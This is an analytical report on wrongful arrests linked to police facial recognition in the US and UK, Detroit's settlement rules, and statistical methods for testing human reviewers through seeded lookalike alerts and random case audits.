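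1. A detective sent the video to the Facial Identification Section.
2. The section found no match and told her so.
3. A few hours later, she filed a report saying that she was uploading a possible match from that section.
4. According to Legal Aid, police records show that the match actually came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division.

If this account is correct, the first review worked, but the detective's department gave her a second chance to get a different answer. Since a "yes" from either unit was enough, a false match was more likely to be accepted. The mistaken label made this worse, because anyone who read her later report would think the main unit had found the match.

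It isn't clear whether a supervisor reviewed the second search. The inspector general found that reviews were missing in the same division, but that doesn't establish that this search went unreviewed.

The New York Times reported that the woman then picked Williams out of a photo line-up. Williams was 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he said the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. Head-and-shoulders photographs would not show that difference, but a detective could have found it by comparing the woman's description with Williams's previous arrest record, which would normally give his height.

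Police arrested Williams in April 2025 and held him for two days on a charge of indecent exposure. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, says prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case ended in July after phone data indicated that he was elsewhere, according to Particle.news' *City Watchdog Urged to Probe NYPD Facial Recognition After Wrongful Arrest*.

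The NYPD replied that it never makes arrests based solely on a match. That may be literally true here, since the woman had also identified the man. But a witness's identification adds little evidence when the software picked the man because he looked like the suspect.

Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes, England, when a search of stored images returned Alvi Choudhury as a possible match. Officers arrested Choudhury, a software engineer, in January 2026 at his home in Southampton, about 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. He said he had never been to Milton Keynes and that the man in the footage looked much younger, the Guardian reported.

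Police had his photograph because they had taken it after an arrest in 2021 that led to no charge. If they had deleted it, the software could not have suggested him.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that racial profiling had influenced the arrest. The force said that the investigating officer had also visually compared the footage with the custody photograph. That check was worth making because it can catch a bad match, but it repeated the software's comparison and provided no independent evidence that Choudhury had been in Milton Keynes.

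This arrest may not have broken the force's rules. The Metropolitan Police's policy, for example, allows a constable to consider whether a reviewed match gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. If Thames Valley Police had a similar policy, the officer could have followed it and still arrested an innocent man whom a phone call to his employer might have cleared.

| Case | Handoff that failed | Established | Alleged or disputed |
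|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | The detective used a line-up that depended on the match | Wrong man arrested; the report had warned that the match was only a lead | Little about the sequence; the city settled his lawsuit |
| Trevis Williams | A second unit supplied a match after the first found none, and nobody acted on the height difference | Arrest, two days in custody and dismissal | The second unit's role, which Legal Aid infers from police records |
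| Alvi Choudhury | The officer's comparison took the place of corroboration | Arrest after a facial recognition match, and release | Whether the arrest was unlawful and whether race influenced it |

### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in June 2024 and agreed to new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. The main ones are:

- Officers may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match combined with a line-up that resulted from it.
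- They may not put a person in a line-up because of a match unless they also have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- It must audit the cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

These rules would have prevented all three arrests if officers had followed them, unless the officers had other evidence that hasn't been made public. The known evidence was a match and a line-up based on it in the two American cases, and a match and an officer's second look at the same faces in Choudhury's. Detroit's line-up rule is better than a general instruction to corroborate a match, because detectives in both American cases could have believed that a witness's choice was corroboration.

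Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, which produced one lead. In 2020 they had used the technology about 70 times by late June, almost always to look for black suspects.

This large fall doesn't show that Detroit's reviewers have become more accurate. Even if none of the nine searches led police to the wrong person, the true error rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence (because 0.72⁹ is about 5%). The rules about what detectives do with a match were tested even less, because only one search produced a match to follow up.

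Detroit's nine searches produced one lead (11%), while 74% of British searches returned a possible match. The figures don't measure the same thing, since the British one counts anything the software suggests and a Detroit lead presumably has to pass a reviewer first. Detroit's low figure is mildly encouraging because its reviewers may be rejecting weak candidates that others would accept. They may also have received nine poor images, most of them of people who weren't in the database.

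The fall could also have had causes other than the settlement. Detroit had restricted facial recognition to serious crimes in 2019, and it tightened its rules again after Woodruff sued in 2023. By 2025 any detective in the city would have known that a bad match could lead to a lawsuit and national news coverage. Better software was also available, although that would normally make searches more attractive.

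Still, a good handoff rule can legitimately reduce the number of searches. A match is less useful to a detective who must find independent evidence before holding a line-up, so the detective may decide not to run a search over a minor theft. If detectives would have followed up badly on most of the searches that stopped, the public lost little. Nobody can establish that from the total number of searches, which doesn't show which crimes went unsolved or whether detectives found the suspects by other means. The city would also need to check that its detectives weren't asking other agencies to run searches for them, as New York's did.

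Some critics want police to use face recognition less. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, sets out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate. On that view, even Detroit's nine searches are too many. People who want police to keep the technology but use it more carefully need evidence from a department that follows rules like Detroit's and still runs hundreds of searches a year.

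### Many arrests, few known errors

Police respond to these cases by comparing them with the results of facial recognition. The Home Office says the technology helps catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". London's live deployments led to 962 arrests in a year, with only ten false alerts. Inspectors who look for failures will also tend to find them, even in a force that handles nearly every match properly.

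This reply is strong for live facial recognition, because officers usually discover a false match on the street and the force counts it. The public can compare the numbers of errors and arrests, even if it can't see how well reviewers performed.

The same reply is much weaker for stored images, because nobody knows both how many arrests followed a search and how many of the people arrested were innocent, and calculating how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest requires both numbers. Suppose that 5% of the 216,000 British searches with a possible match led to an arrest, which would be 10,800 arrests a year. If bad matches led police to arrest the wrong person in one in 1,000 of those cases, there would be about 11 such arrests a year, compared with 108 if the rate were one in 100. A handful of publicised cases is compatible with either figure.

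Publicised cases are a poor guide to whether forces follow their rules, because most people have no way of learning that software picked them out. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported that some American officers had concealed their use of facial recognition by writing that they identified a suspect "through investigative means". An innocent person who reads that in a police report has no reason to ask about the software. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never see the report.

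Inspectors in Britain found that police did not always log their searches. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said this meant people could become suspects without realising why. If an unlogged search leads to a wrongful arrest, the statistics don't distinguish that arrest from other wrongful arrests.

The number of known cases also rises when someone looks for them. None of the eight people in the Post's January 2025 count was arrested in New York, but Legal Aid has since reported seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the city over five years. Legal Aid represents defendants and wants tighter limits on the technology, so an independent reviewer should check those cases. Even if only half were confirmed, they would add substantially to the Post's national count.

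Amnesty International USA and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, obtained more than 2,700 New York Police Department documents. They say the files show that the department stopped tracking the accuracy of its facial recognition in 2015, after finding that the error rate was too high. The software has improved enormously since then, so the department might find a much lower error rate if it resumed tracking.

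An accurate count of mistaken arrests could favour police use of facial recognition. Witnesses also pick the wrong person, and a detective who doesn't use the software may rely on a weaker identification. If, for example, 1% of arrests after a search were mistaken, compared with 3% of comparable arrests based on witnesses, the software would be an improvement even with imperfect handoffs. To make that comparison, forces would need to put the search number on the record of every arrest that followed from a match, and note whether they later released the person because they had the wrong suspect.

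## How can a force test whether its handoffs work?

A force can test its reviewers by mixing alerts with known answers into their normal work, much as airports test baggage screeners. Its ordinary records are much less useful for this, because live facial recognition now makes so few mistakes that careful and careless reviewers can produce almost the same figures. To test what officers and detectives do after the review, a force needs an outsider to check a random sample of closed cases.

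### What a log can measure

A force whose software raises few false alerts should expect a low dismissal rate whether or not its reviewers are paying attention. Only ten of London's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, so a perfect reviewer would have dismissed 0.5% of them, while one who approved everything without looking would have dismissed none. In a typical month, with about 173 alerts, even the perfect reviewer would have had a 43% chance of dismissing none. In the earlier London trials, where at least 30 of 42 alerts were false, a low dismissal rate would have been a clear sign that reviewers were approving false alerts.

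Western Australia's figures are similarly ambiguous. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that, besides the 122 arrests, alerts led officers to 146 registered sex offenders and to ten people for welfare checks. If every arrest followed an alert and nobody appears in two groups, these people and the nine the system wrongly flagged account for 287 of the 292 alerts. Reviewers would then have dismissed at most five alerts, and none of the nine wrong ones. But police may have left dismissed alerts out of the 292.

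The pass rate, the share of false alerts that reviewers let through, seems a better measure, but it can improve when reviewers do worse. This is because, under the College of Policing definition, the operator's own judgement decides whether a dismissed alert counts as false. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss four false alerts and let through six, for a pass rate of 60%. If they also mistakenly dismiss ten correct alerts for wanted people, the force will log 20 false alerts and calculate a pass rate of 30%.

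Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, avoids this problem by counting only matches that officers confirmed or disproved by engaging the person. Her measure, "officer precision", is the share of those matches that were correct. It worked well for the early London trials, where it was 36%, but it is much less useful now. If London officers confirmed every true alert in 2024–25, their precision was 99.7%, and approaching all ten people the software wrongly flagged would have lowered it only to 99.5%.

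A force would learn more from comparing how long each reviewer spends on easy and hard pairs than from the average time per decision, because a two-second average could come from easy pairs or careless reviewers. Someone who takes two seconds over both kinds probably isn't examining the hard ones. Slow decisions aren't necessarily careful, since the reviewer may have been talking to a colleague. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can wait it out before pressing the button.

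Suppose two people separately review London's alerts, and each accepts 10% of the false ones and dismisses 2% of the true ones. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 83 alerts a year, 81 of them true. The disagreement rate would therefore mostly measure how often reviewers reject correct matches. A force could lower the rate by letting reviewers see each other's answers, but that would make the second review less useful.

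**Outcomes by ethnicity, sex and age.** A force can check its reviewers for bias by comparing the decisions they made after false alerts for each group. It doesn't need to estimate who was in the crowd, as it would to check the software for bias. London had too few false alerts for this comparison to reveal much. Its software wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them black, and officers spoke to six of the ten. Even if all six were black, this would happen by chance about 13% of the time if reviewers treated everyone alike.

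### Why ten false alerts are not enough

Suppose reviewers catch all ten of the false alerts that a force receives in a year. If their true pass rate is *p*, the chance of catching all ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the pass rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A perfect year is therefore compatible with reviewers who let through about one false alert in four. The same calculation gives these bounds for other numbers of false alerts:

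| False alerts, all caught | True pass rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The rail trial that Liang reported scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, so it could provide almost no information about the reviewers. London would need 30 years to collect 300 false alerts at its 2024–25 rate. A force could collect 300 much sooner with a seeded test, which uses alerts the force creates itself.

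The bounds apply to the reviewers as a group. If 20 people share the 300 tests, each sees 15, and someone who catches all 15 could still have a pass rate of 18%. The calculation also assumes that the test alerts are as hard as the real ones.

### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports test screeners with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

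Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners missed more than 10% of the test images on average.

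That is good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests. They found that a standard formula predicted the effect of a longer test well:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

Here *k* is how many times longer the new test is. Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 gives 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82.

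The researchers also compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored better on the projected images caught more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of catching an item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Seeded tests will therefore probably be better at ranking a force's reviewers than at predicting how many real errors they will catch.

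Scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test distinguished less well between them. By the final six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 tests, compared with 93 at the start.

### A lookalike test for police

A similar test for facial recognition reviewers could work as follows:

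1. The force photographs volunteers face-on, as in a custody photograph, and films them walking past its cameras.
2. It runs the images through its software and keeps pairs of different people that score above the threshold for an alert.
3. During a normal deployment, the system shows one of these pairs to the operator in the same format as a real alert.
4. The operator decides and gives a reason. If the operator accepts the match, the system blocks the message to the engagement officer and reveals the test.
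5. The system logs the result separately from real alerts and closes the test immediately if a real alert arrives.

Officers couldn't stop the wrong person because of the test, since the volunteer isn't there and they never receive the alert.

Finding enough lookalikes would be difficult. If software wrongly flags three people in a million against a watchlist of 10,000, it makes about one error per 3.3 billion comparisons. To find 300 such pairs by comparing unrelated volunteers, a force would need roughly 1.4 million of them. Recruiting siblings would work better, because they are far more likely to resemble each other. Lowering the match threshold would also produce more pairs, but they would be easier to tell apart than those in real false alerts, so the test would overstate reviewers' accuracy.

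The test also needs true matches, or an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting every alert. Police can get these from the "Blue Watchlist", the staff volunteers who already walk past the camera to test the software. If the volunteers came from another force and walked past unannounced, the force could also use their alerts to measure how often reviewers dismiss a correct match.

The force could also test officers on the street with the help of two brothers who volunteer. One brother's photograph would be added to the watchlist, and the other would walk past the camera carrying proof of his identity. The force could then see whether officers ended the stop once he showed it. A supervisor would have to be close enough to end the test immediately, and nothing on the officers' screens should suggest that the man they stop is dangerous.

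Gunshot reviewers would be easier to test because recordings from firing ranges and firework displays have known sources. For school weapon alerts, staff could announce a drill, have reviewers cancel an alert, and check whether everyone who received it acknowledges the cancellation.

### Objections to seeded tests

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system added the threat to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it added the threat to a bag. This suggests that police should use test footage from the same cameras and locations as the real deployment, and replace the pairs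 regularly.

Testing often enough to learn something also makes false alerts more common than they really are. Manchester averaged 11 real alerts per deployment, so adding one false alert each time would make about one alert in 12 false, compared with one in 208 in London. Research cited by Mueller and colleagues showed that rare mismatches are easier to miss. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs. A force should therefore treat its test pass rate as a likely overestimate of how often operators catch false alerts in live work. It could run most tests in separate sessions and add a few to live work to see whether the results differ.

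Tests may also change how reviewers behave. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. Police reviewers might catch more lookalikes but dismiss more wanted people. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image. A force that only wants fewer errors might do as well with a second reviewer, but it would still need tests to measure how well the pair perform.

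The strongest reason not to use custody photographs is that the people in them never agreed to take part, although the photographs would supply plenty of lookalikes. An operator who sees a man's face in a test might also later remember him as a suspect. Volunteers can agree to a specific use and withdraw later. Computer-generated faces would avoid the consent problem, but reviewers might learn to spot them.

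### What British Transport Police measures

The British Transport Police policy describes accuracy as a combination of the software's performance and human decisions. It measures accuracy with the true recognition rate, which covers only the software, and the false alert rate before and after the operator's review. OSAC also recommends measuring both the software's performance and the human decisions.

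| Indicator in the policy | What it measures | What a test of the human step would add |
|---|---|---|
| True recognition rate | How often volunteers on the watchlist set off a correct alert | How often reviewers accept those alerts |
| False alert rate before review | Software errors per face scanned | Nothing, since no person is involved yet |
| False alert rate after review | Errors left once the operator has dismissed some alerts | Alerts with known answers, so that operators don't mark their own work |
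| Recognition time | How fast the software responds | Time from the alert to the operator's decision and the officer's |
| Arrests and charges directly from alerts | Results of correct matches | How officers treated people after wrong ones |

An operator who dismissed every alert would have a false alert rate of zero after review. None of the indicators directly measures how many wanted people that operator would miss, though a commander might notice that arrests had stopped.

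The force also collects public feedback after each deployment and sorts it into positive, neutral and negative. This could help identify rude or frightening stops that the other figures miss, but it provides no information about the alerts that reviewers dismissed.

### Random audits of closed cases

Someone has to read the case files to establish whether a detective looked for other evidence before making an arrest, because seeded tests can't show this. The sample should be random and include searches that led to no arrest. A force that chooses its own cases may pick those that were handled well, and a sample drawn from complaints would miss people who don't know that police used the software.

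An auditor should first compare the images without knowing the outcome, since a match is easier to criticise once it has turned out to be wrong. The auditor can then read the file in date order to check what evidence police had at the time of the arrest and whether every required reviewer had already approved the match. If 5% of arrests after a match had no independent evidence behind them, a random sample of 60 arrests would include at least one such case about 95% of the time. A force would need to sample several hundred to estimate the percentage well.

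This method suits searches of stored images best. For live alerts, the auditor would usually have to compare the faces on the day of the deployment, before police delete the images.

Radiya-Dixit designed her audit for people outside the police. She applied it to three British facial recognition trials and found that none had ensured a reliable human reviewer. Outsiders can be more critical than colleagues, but they often must rely on what a force publishes. A sensible arrangement would be for the police inspectorate to choose the cases and publish the results, with trained examiners from another force comparing the faces. The inspectorate could include a few cases with known answers to check the examiners too.

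### What should happen after a bad result

A force should decide in advance which test results will require action, or managers will be tempted to explain away bad ones. The right response depends on where the problem is.

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer passes far more lookalikes than colleagues do | Skill or attention | Retrain and retest before the person reviews alone again |
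| Most reviewers fail on dim images | Lighting or camera | Improve the images, raise the threshold or add a second reviewer |
| Reviewers dismiss many true test alerts | Too much caution, or old watchlist photographs | Retrain, or replace the photographs |
| Officers repeatedly arrest people without corroboration | Officers don't know the rule or ignore it | Suspend use until a new audit shows that they follow it |

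Airports already do something like the first of these. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening. With only 15 tests each, some good police reviewers will score badly by chance, so a force should collect about 200 results before a score alone affects someone's job. It can offer extra training much sooner.

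A force might set a maximum pass rate of 10% for its reviewers as a group. If they let through 45 of 300 lookalikes, the estimated rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 20%, so the force can be fairly sure they exceed the limit. If they let through 30, the interval is 7% to 14%, which includes 10%, so the force should keep testing. It could raise the threshold in the meantime, but the system would then miss more genuine matches.

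Arrests without corroboration are more urgent. A force should investigate the first one an audit finds, without waiting for a confidence interval, and suspend searches if the practice turns out to be common. A Silver Commander can stop a live deployment, but the force also needs to name a senior officer who can suspend searches of stored images.
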